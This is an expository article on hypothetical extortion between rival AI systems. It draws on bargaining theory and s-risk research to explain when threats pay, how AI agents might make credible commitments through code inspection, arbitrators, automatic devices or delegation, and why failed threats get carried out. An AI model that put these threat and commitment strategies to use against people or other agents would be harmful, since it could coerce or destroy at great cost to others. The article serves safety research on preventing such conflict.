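# Extortion and executed threats between rival AI systems

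## Threats, commitments and worlds with many powerful AIs

Extortion between rival AI systems is a hypothetical scenario in which one powerful AI agent threatens to cause something that another disvalues, in order to obtain resources or concessions. AI safety researchers study the scenario because, if a threat failed, an agent with great resources might carry it out, and the harm could be very large. Some of these researchers use the word s-risk for a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, and call such a risk agential when an agent causes the suffering deliberately. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* counts threats among the agential s-risks, whether they arise from attempts at extortion or from escalating conflicts.

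Many of the tools for analysing the scenario come from the theory of bargaining that economists and strategists worked out in the 1950s, with wage disputes, kidnappings and nuclear deterrence in mind. That theory explains well how a threat can benefit the agent that makes it. It is less useful for explaining why anyone would carry a threat out, since once the threat has failed, the harm helps neither side.

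### One power or several

Extortion between rival AI systems needs at least two agents that can hurt each other and that no higher authority can restrain. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the opposite condition a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could contain many agents with goals of their own, as a liberal state does. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

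In a multipolar world, several agents with different goals hold power and none can impose its will on the rest. If AI systems come to hold the power that human institutions hold now, one system might gain a lead large enough to keep all others from catching up, or several might advance at a similar pace with no law that anyone could enforce over all of them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers the second case and compares it with international relations today, where states often fail to make binding peace agreements even when all of them would prefer one.

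Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He cited the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to states and international bodies, as well as technologies such as better surveillance, but called the question open. Even if he is right, several powers could coexist for a long time first, and an agent could make and carry out threats during that time.

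### What makes a proposal a threat

In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally, so their balances measure how well they do. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, but doing so costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from him and says she will press it if he does not pay. There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
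| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

A threat is a conditional commitment to harm another agent, at a loss or no gain to oneself, unless it complies with a demand. Alice is the threatener and Bob the target. Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain resources or concessions, as Alice is attempting. If she pressed the button because Bob had refused, that would be an executed threat. *Extortion and trade negotiations* lists conditions that a situation must meet to count as extortion, and Alice's meets them. The target's surrender must be the best outcome for the threatener, and Bob's surrender is Alice's best outcome, at $11,000. Surrender must leave the target worse off than if nothing had happened, and Bob would lose $1,000. Carrying out the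 threat must be worse for the threatener than letting the matter drop, and it would leave Alice $500 poorer.

That last condition separates a threat from a warning. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would have reason to call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would much prefer not to. A warning truthfully tells the listener what the speaker will want to do, but the listener has reason to doubt a threat because the speaker will not want to carry it out.

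Retaliation also leaves both parties worse off, but it responds to a harmful or uncooperative act by the other side. Baumann suggests a practical reason why people condemn extortion but tolerate proportionate retaliation: the possibility of extortion harms most agents, while the possibility of retaliation can benefit most of them by keeping agents cooperative.

An agent makes an offer when it proposes to leave the other party better off for agreeing, and a threat when it proposes to leave the other party worse off for refusing. Better and worse are measured against what philosophers call the baseline. A workable baseline is what the agent would have done if it weren't trying to influence the other party. For example, Alice may say she will destroy Bob's money unless he meets her demand. She gains nothing from destroying it, so she would have left him alone if she had no demand to back up,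 which makes her proposal a threat.

In harder cases, philosophers disagree about where to set the baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on ethics, describes a dispute between Robert Nozick and Harry Frankfurt. Nozick compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they had expected to be, yet he is only making them a worse offer. He proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the proposal with how the other party would fare without the proposer's contribution. Without the merchant, customers would have no goods to buy, so even the higher price counts as an offer.

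Other accounts set the baseline by moral standards, such as what the parties owe each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* places Alan Wertheimer's work among these and adds that he thought several baselines useful, depending on what is at issue. The same notes include an example of how easily a definition of coercion can be too broad. Smith watches television, Jones strongly disapproves, and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee. On one account, Smith is coercing Jones, but most people would probably hesitate to agree, since Smith was watching television for his own pleasure all along.

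Baumann tries to define the default as "what you would have done if you were just maximizing your own utility", but this definition handles laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency poorly. A pure egoist would walk past by default, so under this definition the state extorts him when it demands that he help or face punishment. Yet the average person benefits from such laws and considers them legitimate.

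The payoffs alone cannot settle these disputes, because extortion and trade can have the same ones. Compared with the outcome in which Alice presses the button, payment leaves Alice $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off, so the two could be bargaining over a surplus of $10,500. Extortion differs from trade in what would have happened without the demand and, as Baumann notes, in its effect on onlookers. Giving in to extortion invites more of it, and a successful trade attracts more trade. If an agent means to refuse threats but accept trades, its choice of baseline affects which demands it refuses, and two agents with different baselines could each regard the other as the extortionist.

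### Alice and Bob without a commitment

Suppose that Alice and Bob meet once, that each knows everything in the table, and that Alice cannot commit in advance to pressing. We can solve this game by starting from the last move, where Bob has refused and Alice must decide whether to press. Pressing would leave her with $9,500 instead of $10,000, and destroying Bob's money now would not bring her the $1,000, so she does not press.

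One move earlier, Bob can foresee this. He will have $9,000 if he pays and $10,000 if he refuses, so he refuses. At the first move, Alice can foresee his refusal, so she has no reason to threaten him. Neither loses any money, even though Alice has a weapon that could ruin Bob at a cost of a twentieth of her wealth.

Her threat would be no stronger if the button destroyed ten times as much, because Bob would still expect her to keep her $500. Daniel Ellsberg used a small game to describe the same difficulty in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture that RAND reprinted in 1968. In the game, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can then accept the answer or punish it. Ellsberg observed that a threat is usually implausible because carrying it out would hurt the threatener or even be irrational.

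### Alice and Bob with a commitment

Now suppose that Alice can make a credible commitment, which is a binding of one's future conduct that others can verify or have good reason to believe. Before Bob answers, she gives up control of the button, leaving it set to go off only if the money does not arrive. Bob can see that she cannot reverse this. He will have $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, so he pays. Alice ends with $11,000, and she bound herself because she foresaw this outcome. Since the button does not go off, she never spends the $500.

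Alice could have demanded far more, since Bob would have been better off paying any amount below $10,000 than refusing. Her own cost of carrying out the threat doesn't matter, because she expects never to bear it. If pressing the button cost her $5,000, the threat would work just as well, provided that Bob believed it. Schelling criticised game theorists who held that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. In his analysis, a threat's success depends on whether the target believes that the threatener must carry it out.

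Alice also has to bind herself conditionally. If she committed to pressing the button whatever Bob did, he would have no reason to pay. Schelling therefore distinguished an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a reaction to what the other party does. Bob also needs assurance that paying will spare him. Here he has it, because once paid, Alice would lose $500 by pressing the button. He has no assurance that she won't make a second demand, but the example leaves that problem out by letting them meet only once.

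The order of moves also matters. If Bob had already made it impossible for himself to pay, and Alice had known it, binding herself would have cost her $500 and gained her nothing. Baumann finds no obvious solution even when two agents can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. The threatener might hold back because it foresees that the target will refuse, or the target might give in because it foresees that the threatener will verifiably commit.

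### How binding oneself can pay

Alice can profit from losing the power to change her mind. This seems odd, since an extra option she need not use ought to be harmless. Schelling (1956) made this paradox the centre of his theory in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of his book. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In a later reminiscence, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it in practice for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

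His example of a house sale shows the mechanism without any threat of harm. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. His claim is now true, so a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. The tactic can fail if the seller pays the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, or if the seller has already bound himself to a price of $19,000, in which case there is no sale.

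Ellsberg listed four techniques by which a threatener can make a threat plausible. The first is to bind oneself irrevocably, as Alice did. The second is to put up a forfeit. Suppose Alice deposits $600 that she will lose if Bob refuses and she then fails to press. Backing down would cost her $600 and pressing would cost her $500, so she would rather press, and Bob knows it. The third is to leave the victim unsure of what would be rational for the threatener, and the fourth is to appear irrational or actually be irrational. These last two are less certain because they work by influencing the victim's beliefs. Estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is ultimately an art that can't be reduced to logic.

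It is uncertain whether AI systems could bind themselves more firmly than people can. Early discussions in AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would be transparent enough to verify what another would do by inspecting its source code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, whose references run to 2020, questions whether this fits systems produced by large-scale training, which may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. It sketches a sequence in which early systems are poor at commitment despite superhuman ability elsewhere, and later ones rebuild themselves to be easier to read because that allows more trade. Inspection would still leave gaps, because an agent could change something in its surroundings before letting others inspect it. These conjectures are not based on experiments. Credible commitment would help peaceful agreements hold, but it would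 also make threats more effective.

### Why execution is a puzzle

Bob doesn't lose his $10,000 in either version of the game, because Alice has no reason to threaten him without a commitment and gets what she wants with one. Schelling stated the second result more generally, saying that the more certain a threatener is to follow through, the less likely he is to have to. Alice and Bob hold $20,000 between them both before the threat and after Bob pays, but they would have only $9,500 left if she pressed the button. With full information and a binding commitment, Alice would never make a demand that she expected Bob to refuse, so an executed threat must come from something this simple game leaves out, such as a misjudgment of the other side or conflicting commitments.

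A failed threat need not end in harm. Schelling pointed out that after the refusal and before the punishment, both parties would like to undo the commitment. The threat has lost its purpose by then, and only the commitment gives the threatener a reason to carry it out. But different ways of backing out favour different sides, and a threatener who has staked his reputation must find a way to save it. The two may therefore be unable to cooperate on an escape that both want. An explanation of executed threats has to cover both why the threat failed and why the parties did not then call it off.

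## The argument that rival AIs would gain from extortion

Alice's threat works because the example gives her a cheap weapon, a target with money she wants, a way to bind herself and no police to worry about. People who expect extortion between AI systems think that powerful systems could often be in a similar position. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Several powerful AI systems hold different values, so one of them can care a great deal about an outcome to which another is indifferent.
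2. Each controls resources or choices that the others want.
3. AI systems can bind their future conduct cheaply, and others can verify that they have done so.
4. Harming what another system values can cost less than the concession that the threat wins.
5. No authority can stop them.

If all five hold, some AI systems could expect to gain by threatening others. No system has to enjoy causing harm for the argument to work.

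The first premise could be true even if every system served its owners well. Anni Leskelä points out in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* that human goals can contradict one another, and that broadly aligned systems could come to favour different outcomes because their tasks and histories differ. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that better reasoning would remove such differences. Their essay for Forethought, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), asks whether people with different moral views could reach a very good future together. It compares moral reflection to a walk by two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close after 10 metres, but far apart after 100 miles.

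The second premise fails if the target owns nothing that the threatener can use. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob has a PhD instead of money and that Alice has a button that would annul it. Pressing it would hurt Bob, but Alice can't extort him because he has nothing she wants. Powerful AI systems would probably control things that others could use, and even very wealthy systems might still demand more. In his summary of Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill suggests that once many groups have met their easily satisfied wants, they might come to value each further unit of resources as much as the last. He thinks mutually beneficial trade between such groups would be much less likely. That would weaken one reason not to make threats, which is that a threatener usually gives up later trade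 with its target.

### Who holds the view

Baumann called threats "an important form of agential s-risks" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). The post appeared on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on reducing s-risks from advanced AI, where researchers publish their own ideas. CLR itself said in an overview of its research on interactions between AI systems that it believed several agential s-risks were among the largest s-risks when the size of each is weighted by its probability.

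That strong claim about priorities compares s-risks only with each other, so it does not give a probability of extortion. The category also includes harm by agents that want to hurt others for its own sake. The overview states the opinion that catastrophic conflict between AI systems is more likely than many people concerned with the long-term future appreciate, but it concedes that "some very smart people disagree" and does not try to make the full case.

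Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a very good future is for groups with different values to bargain, so that each gets most of what it wants. Threats could spoil this, because agents able to strike such bargains could also extort one another. MacAskill lists threats among three big challenges for futures of this kind and says they might be quite hard to prevent. He and Moorhouse also think it isn't obvious that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

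Both authors treat the problem as serious, but Forethought's essay says that they "have not particularly dug into this issue". They explain that little public writing exists because learning about threats can make threats more likely, so researchers hesitate to spread their work. This caution is understandable, but it leaves outsiders with little to check and no way to tell whether unpublished work has strengthened or weakened the argument.

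### When a threat pays

Once Alice had bound herself in the first example, Bob was certain to pay, so the cost of pressing the button did not matter to her. A threatener who might meet with a refusal has to take that cost into account. Let *d* be the demand, *c* the cost of carrying out the threat, *k* the cost of making the commitment, and *p* the probability that the target yields. The threatener pays *k* whatever happens. With probability *p* she gains *d*, and with probability 1 − *p* she has to carry out the threat and loses *c*. Her expected gain is therefore

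*p*·*d* − (1 − *p*)·*c* − *k*

and the threat pays if this is greater than zero. Rearranging gives

*p* > (*c* + *k*) / (*d* + *c*).

For Alice, *d* is $1,000 and *c* is $500. If committing herself costs nothing, the threshold is 500/1,500, or one third. Suppose she threatens ten people this way and four yield. She collects $4,000, spends $3,000 carrying out the other six threats, and ends $1,000 ahead. The six who refused lose $60,000 in total. Extortion can therefore be profitable even if most threats fail and the threatener carries out every failed threat.

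Alice's decision now depends on the cost of pressing the button. If it costs $5,000, she would need a probability of more than five in six. If the cost of commitment, *k*, is at least as large as *d*, no probability is high enough. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that making a threat can also take preparation and damage the threatener's reputation. He expects the effects on reputation to hurt the threatener on balance in most cases, but he is far from sure, because carrying out threats also makes others fear the threatener.

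A high cost of commitment would reduce the harm in some ways, but Baumann suggests that it could also lead threateners to make larger threats and demands. Under the formula, a larger demand can be worthwhile with a lower chance of success. If *k* is $600, a demand for $1,000 needs a 73% chance, while a demand for $5,000 needs only 20%. The larger demand also gives the target more reason to refuse, so the threatener has to weigh the two effects.

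The target has a calculation of its own. Let *h* be the harm that the threat would do and *q* the target's estimate of the probability that the threatener will carry it out. Refusing costs the target *q*·*h* on average, and paying costs *d*. If it looks only at this encounter, and trusts that payment will spare it, it yields when

*d* < *q*·*h*.

Bob has $10,000 to lose, so he would pay $1,000 if he thought the threat was more than 10% likely to be carried out. This calculation leaves out the further threats that paying might invite, which are the starting point for refusal policies.

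A device that makes commitment cheaper and lets the target verify it lowers *k* and raises *q*, and a higher *q* makes the target more likely to yield. Suppose that binding herself costs Alice $600 and that Bob, who can't check whether she has done it, puts the chance of execution at 5%. He expects to lose $500 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so he refuses. Then a new device lets Alice bind herself for $10 in a way that Bob can inspect. Her threshold falls from 73% to 34%. Bob now puts the chance of execution at, say, 95%, so he expects to lose $9,500 by refusing, and he pays.

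The formula assumes that Alice has really tied her hands and so can't back down after a refusal.

### Baumann's conditions for feasible extortion

Baumann uses three ratios to assess the same question in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. The first, *r*₁, is what the threatener can gain divided by what it can lose, or *d*/*c* in the notation above. The second, *r*₂, is the target's loss from giving in divided by the further amount it would lose if the threatener carried out the threat, or *d*/(*h* − *d*). The third, *t*, is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener, or *h*/*c*. As a rule of thumb, he expects extortion to work well only if *r*₁ is above 1, *r*₂ is below 1 and *t* is above 1. He thinks one unfavourable ratio is enough to make extortion infeasible.

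The table applies his definitions to Alice and Bob, mostly with variations that he discusses himself.

| Version of the example | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands $1,000 and pressing costs her $500 | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Pressing costs her $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Pressing costs her $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| She demands $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| She demands $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 |

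Bob might well pay $10 to protect $10,000, but Alice would be risking $500 to get it, so she would need a 98% chance of success. A demand for $9,000 would be very profitable for her, but it would leave Bob with so little that he might as well refuse and risk losing the $10,000.

If commitment is free, the first condition (*r*₁ above 1) holds exactly when the threat would be profitable if the target had a 50% chance of yielding. The second (*r*₂ below 1) holds exactly when the target would yield to a threat that had a 50% chance of being carried out. Any threat that meets both must do more than twice as much harm as it costs, so the third condition adds nothing for a given demand. It becomes useful when the threatener can choose how much to ask for. A demand meets the first two conditions if it is more than *c* and less than half of *h*, which for Alice is any sum between $500 and $5,000.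 If the harm were no more than twice the cost, no demand would meet both.

If these cut-offs were strict requirements, they would conflict with Schelling's point that a threat can succeed even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener as much as the target. Baumann accepts that there seems to be "no fundamental obstacle" to extortion when *t* is 1, and leaves open how credibility fits into his framework. The ratios are more useful when each side is unsure what the other will do.

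The fourth premise depends on the first. Two systems that share many values can't easily hurt each other without hurting themselves, so overlap in values raises *c*. For this reason, Baumann proposes reducing the divergence in values between agents. He also suggests that a potential target hide what it cares about, so that a threatener can't find the most effective threat.

### How AI systems might bind themselves

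Whether AI systems could make verifiable commitments using few resources depends on the mechanisms available, which Leskelä surveys in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*. In her view, a good mechanism would suit many kinds of commitment, work for different kinds of AI system and require few resources compared with what is at stake. She finds no candidate that obviously does all three.

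The oldest idea is for AI systems to read each other's code. Two systems whose goals took a compact mathematical form might merge those goals and act as one. Trained systems may be too opaque for this. Leskelä adds that systems trained independently could be worse than people at showing that they are honest, because people share an evolutionary history and adaptations for social life. She considers whether a system built in separate modules would be easier to check, but doubts that useful reasoning can be divided that way. An agent might also use a trustworthy-looking module for dishonest ends. Even a system whose decisions others can interpret may be hard to predict in a particular negotiation.

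One reader replied that it might be easier for an advanced system to examine another than for the other to hide its intentions. The reader suggested that an agent might need only to commit to acting through one particular neural network, whose behaviour others could then verify.

Rival systems could instead build an arbitrator together, with far more computing power than any of them and no goals beyond checking whether a promise is sincere. If they all watched over its construction, none could secretly bias it. But nobody knows how much more capable than the systems it would have to be. Leskelä notes that researchers still can't explain most of the behaviour of a nematode worm with 302 neurons, although they have mapped how those neurons connect. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the systems improved, and it could use up more resources than the bargains it made possible were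 worth. Its builders might forbid its use for extortion, since extortion would leave them worse off on average.

A network of trust would take fewer resources. Suppose agents A and B can verify each other because they share many components, and B and C can because they share a history. A and C can then reach an agreement through B, even though they can't verify each other directly. Leskelä regards this as a rough sketch. Such links would depend mostly on how the agents came into being, though developers could create some deliberately.

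Simple automatic devices avoid the problem of reading a mind. If a device responds to its surroundings in an obvious way, an observer needs to understand only its mechanism. Armies and companies achieve something similar when they commit troops or money that they can't recall. But automatic devices are inflexible, a false alarm can set them off, and they can't represent most of the contracts that agents might want.

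Under strategic delegation, an agent appoints a representative with different incentives. A manager whose only task is to keep a company in its market will respond to threats differently from an owner who wants profit. The owner may get a better result if a rival knows this, but the rival has to believe that the manager's incentives are real and that the owner can't overrule him. An AI delegate might be as hard to understand as the system that appointed it. Leskelä considers training a delegate for one negotiation, in a way that others can observe, but someone would still have to enforce the result, and enforcement probably requires a more general and less transparent agent.

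Finally, agents that expect to meet again can build a reputation for keeping their word, as people do, but this works badly when the stakes keep rising. An agent could be honest in small matters and then break its word in a large one, especially if winning would leave it with few rivals to deal with. Another reader of the post pointed out that agents could also use early dealings to divide important decisions into many small ones, which would make honesty worthwhile for longer.

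### The same tools for cooperation and refusal

The third premise is the weakest of the five. Commitment may not be easy for AI systems, and if it is, it will affect more than threats.

Leskelä thinks that AI systems would find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion, because most of her commitment mechanisms require the other party's help. A trading partner has good reason to put effort into confirming that a promise is binding, while the target of a threat has no such reason and can refuse to examine the commitment. Human institutions have a similar bias, since a lawyer can write an enforceable contract for a sale but not for extortion. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because they are easy to understand without cooperation and suit destruction better than complicated trade. So the premise could hold for crude threats even if the more sophisticated mechanisms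 never worked.

The theory of games in which agents can read each other's code gives some support to both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If each player instead submits a program that can read the other's before it moves, both could submit one that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Neither player would then gain by changing its program, because the other's program would defect. Moshe Tennenholtz published this result in 2004, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites it as one way AI agents could differ strategically from people.

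Being able to make a commitment conditional on another player's is essential here. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-sided promise to cooperate achieves nothing, since the other player will exploit it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that in some other games, an agent can do better by ruling out some of its own threats, because this encourages others to cooperate. In those games, an agent that can commit easily would gain by giving up such threats.

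But the ability to predict others can also do harm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes 2023 work by Kovarik and colleagues on agents that can simulate each other at some loss to themselves. Simulation helped when distrust was the only obstacle to cooperation, but in other cases it made new threats possible and left the agents worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers of many AI systems interacting, calls credible commitment "dual-use" for this reason. Even a binding promise to spare a target that complies can strengthen extortion, because it removes one of the target's reasons to refuse.

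Targets could use the same tools to commit to refusal. If enough of them did so, and threateners could see it, the probability *p* would fall below Alice's threshold of one third and her threats would lose money. Baumann thinks it is an open question whether commitment mechanisms generally favour the threatener or the target, though he expects whichever side has more of them to have an advantage. Better prediction may not favour the threatener either, and he reports an argument that it can benefit the weaker predictor. If an AI system can predict a person's actions perfectly, it can detect when the person has resolved never to pay. The person can't verify the system's resolve in the same way, so only the person's commitment can influence the other side.

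There is little practical experience to settle the matter. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played by writing programs that their opponents could read, and they learned to analyse and adapt to the opposing code. These were small games with known rules, and they show only that committing through readable code is technically possible. Agents outside the laboratory may be unable or unwilling to reveal their code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* said in February 2025 that agents with the power to commit were not yet widespread. It added that they might spread because some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people an incentive to hand control to AI agents.

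The third premise, that commitment is easy, therefore supports the conclusion only if some threateners can also bind themselves earlier or more convincingly than their targets can bind themselves to refuse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which considers a world where many companies supply AI systems that act for users, raises the possibility of an "arms race" in the commitments these systems make. In such a race, each side would have reason to commit before it knew what the other had done.

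## Why some threats would be carried out

A threatener who commits too early may find that its target had already committed to refuse. Alice then has to spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, and neither gains anything. Political scientists have long asked why states fight wars that benefit neither side, and much of the thinking about conflict between AI systems starts from their answers.

### The puzzle of costly fighting

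In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war harms both sides. Both would have done better to agree to the war's eventual settlement without fighting. He set aside explanations that rely on irrational leaders, or on leaders who leave soldiers and citizens to bear the harm, and asked what could stop rational states from settling beforehand.

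In his example, two parties have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ as shares of the prize, both sides prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ to fighting. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive fight would leave more room for agreement.

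After a threat is refused, there are also deals that both sides would prefer to seeing it carried out. Pressing Alice's button would cost Bob $10,000 and Alice $500. Both would prefer almost any alternative, from Bob handing over nearly everything he owns to Alice paying him nearly $500 to release her from the commitment.

Fearon criticised the common view that wars happen because no world government prevents them. The lack of a government explains why states are free to use force, but not why they fight when another outcome would be better for both. Similarly, if no authority governed AI systems, they would be free to make threats, but this would not give them a reason to carry out the threats that failed.

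Fearon accepted two explanations for why states fight. They may have private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. He thought a third explanation, that they can't divide what they are fighting over, was logically possible but less convincing. Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, asks how well these explanations apply to artificial general intelligences (AI systems with broadly human capabilities), which, unlike states, might be able to inspect each other. He keeps the first two and adds one that Fearon had assumed away, that the parties may fail to coordinate on a peaceful settlement even when one is available.

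### Why each side hides what it knows

If each party in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80 and no split could satisfy both. But at least one of them must be wrong, and they could find out which by comparing what they know. Explaining war therefore requires explaining why they don't make that comparison.

In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. According to Fearon, German leaders gave this little weight because they knew that Russia had reason to say it whether or not it was true. The German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In Fearon's model, such statements carry little information because, if words alone could persuade a rival to demand less, every state would use them, however unwilling it was to fight. Signals that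 require some sacrifice, such as mobilising troops, are more informative because a less determined state might not want to make it. But such signals often work by creating a real risk of war.

States also conceal their strengths. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how well its own army would fight. Japan might have won concessions by convincing Russia of this, but Russia had no reason to believe an announcement. A state that reveals its plans can also lose the advantage they give it.

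### Forty refusers among a hundred targets

Private information can lead a threatener to make threats that she knows she will sometimes have to carry out. Suppose Alice can threaten 100 people who each own $10,000, as Bob does. Sixty would yield to a binding threat, and 40 have already bound themselves to refuse. She knows these numbers but can't tell which people are which. She demands $1,000 from each, and carrying out a threat costs her $500. Her average gain from a threat is

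0.6 · $1,000 − 0.4 · $500 = $400,

so she makes all 100 threats. The 60% chance of success is well above her threshold of one third.

| | The 60 who yield | The 40 who refuse | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Alice's wealth | +$60,000 | −$20,000 | +$40,000 |
| Change in the targets' wealth | −$60,000 | −$400,000 | −$460,000 |
| Change in total wealth | $0 | −$420,000 | −$420,000 |

The expected destruction from each threat is 0.4 · $10,500 = $4,200, more than ten times what Alice expects to gain. Nobody has miscalculated, since Alice knew from the start that she would carry out 40 threats, and the refusers may have had good reasons for committing to refuse before they met her.

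Some of Alice's threats fail because she doesn't know in advance which targets will refuse. She would save $500 each time if she could let a refuser off, but the other 60 pay only because they believe the threat is binding. If her commitment made an exception for anyone who held out firmly enough, they would hold out too.

A target that would refuse to pay would want to warn the threatener in advance. But a target that would pay can make the same claim for free, and would save $1,000 if she believed it, so she learns nothing from the claim.

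A smaller demand is more likely to be paid but brings in less when it is. Robert Powell (2006) describes a similar trade-off between states, where a larger offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the state that makes it, and the best offer usually carries some risk of war. Suppose the 40 would pay up to $300 but had bound themselves to refuse anything more. If Alice demanded $300, everyone would pay and she would destroy nothing. Demanding $1,000 still brings her $400 on average, so she demands $1,000 and carries out 40 threats.

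### What inspection could solve

If Alice could identify the refusers, she would leave them alone and have no threats to carry out. She would still extort $60,000 from the others and would save $20,000, while the refusers would keep $400,000. So both she and the refusers would benefit if refusers could reliably prove that they would refuse. AI systems might be able to do this if they could open their decision-making to inspection.

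Clifton describes a well-known argument that agents able to prove their determination would do so one after another. The most determined reveal it because weaker rivals will then give in to them. The next most determined then reveal theirs, since others would take silence as a sign of weakness, and so on down the line. The argument can break down if revealing one fact means revealing another, such as a secret weapon or a vulnerability that the other side could exploit. AI systems might solve this by copying themselves and having the copies inspect one another and report back only what the bargain requires. If agents can disclose information on condition that the other side won't misuse it, and can commit to the resulting deal, a peaceful outcome that wastes nothing is always available to them.

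So intelligence should remove much of the problem if it brings these abilities, but Clifton gives reasons to doubt that it always would. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they could redesign themselves or understand how a rival works. A system that could build a more transparent successor might fall behind while building it. Even very advanced civilisations could be too complicated to inspect if the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run computationally demanding simulations of what they would do in many situations.

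Partial progress toward credible commitment could also make matters worse. Suppose that binding herself costs Alice $450 per threat. Her average gain of $400 doesn't cover this, so she threatens no one. If a new device removes that cost, she makes all 100 threats and destroys $420,000 in total. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could embolden threateners in this way and increase losses overall. He says CLR's internal modelling, which outsiders can't check, supports the point.

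Agents may also disagree even when neither is hiding anything in particular. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any disagreement must come from different information. The overview of research by the Center on Long-Term Risk is less confident of this. One system's observations of another's behaviour may fit many different theories about it, especially if the other has tried to mask its intentions. Two systems that start from different assumptions could then disagree about whether a threat is credible. Suppose Alice expects Bob to think there is a 50% chance she will press the button. He would then pay $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000. If his assumptions lead him to an estimate of 5% instead, his expected loss is only $500, so he refuses and Alice presses the button. A more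 intelligent Bob would draw better conclusions from the evidence, but he might still not have enough of it.

A threatener can even punish a target that complied, if it mistakenly believes the target refused. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists mistaken observations as a separate cause of conflict, and gives the example of a false detection of a nuclear launch that nearly led to catastrophe. Better instruments would make such mistakes rarer, but a threatener that has given up the ability to change its mind could not correct those that still occur.

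The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects people and AI systems to disagree unusually often about how strong each side is. Some of his reasons would also apply to two rival AI systems. Test scores don't translate into odds of winning a conflict, trained systems are hard to interpret and can behave unexpectedly in new conditions, and there would be no record of earlier wars to learn from. He also expects people and AIs to analyse evidence in different ways, which may be less of a problem between two AI systems trained by similar methods.

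### Promises that no one can rely on

Two AI systems can end up fighting even without private information if they can't make binding promises. Suppose they compete for $100, and a fight would destroy $20 of it. The stronger system has a 70% chance of winning today, so fighting is worth $56 to it. But its rival is improving, and next year the odds will be reversed. The rival would willingly promise to leave it $60, since keeping $40 is better than the $24 the rival could expect from fighting today. Next year, however, the rival could expect $56 from fighting, so it would leave the declining system at most $44. Unless something makes the promise binding, the declining system does better to fight now, though both would prefer the promised split.

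Goldstein expects rapid shifts in power with AI, because systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly and may eventually improve themselves. Gradual shifts leave the parties more room to adjust their bargain. He also points out that some bargains would shift power. If the dispute is over whether an AI may improve itself, letting it improve a little makes it a little stronger in the next round of bargaining.

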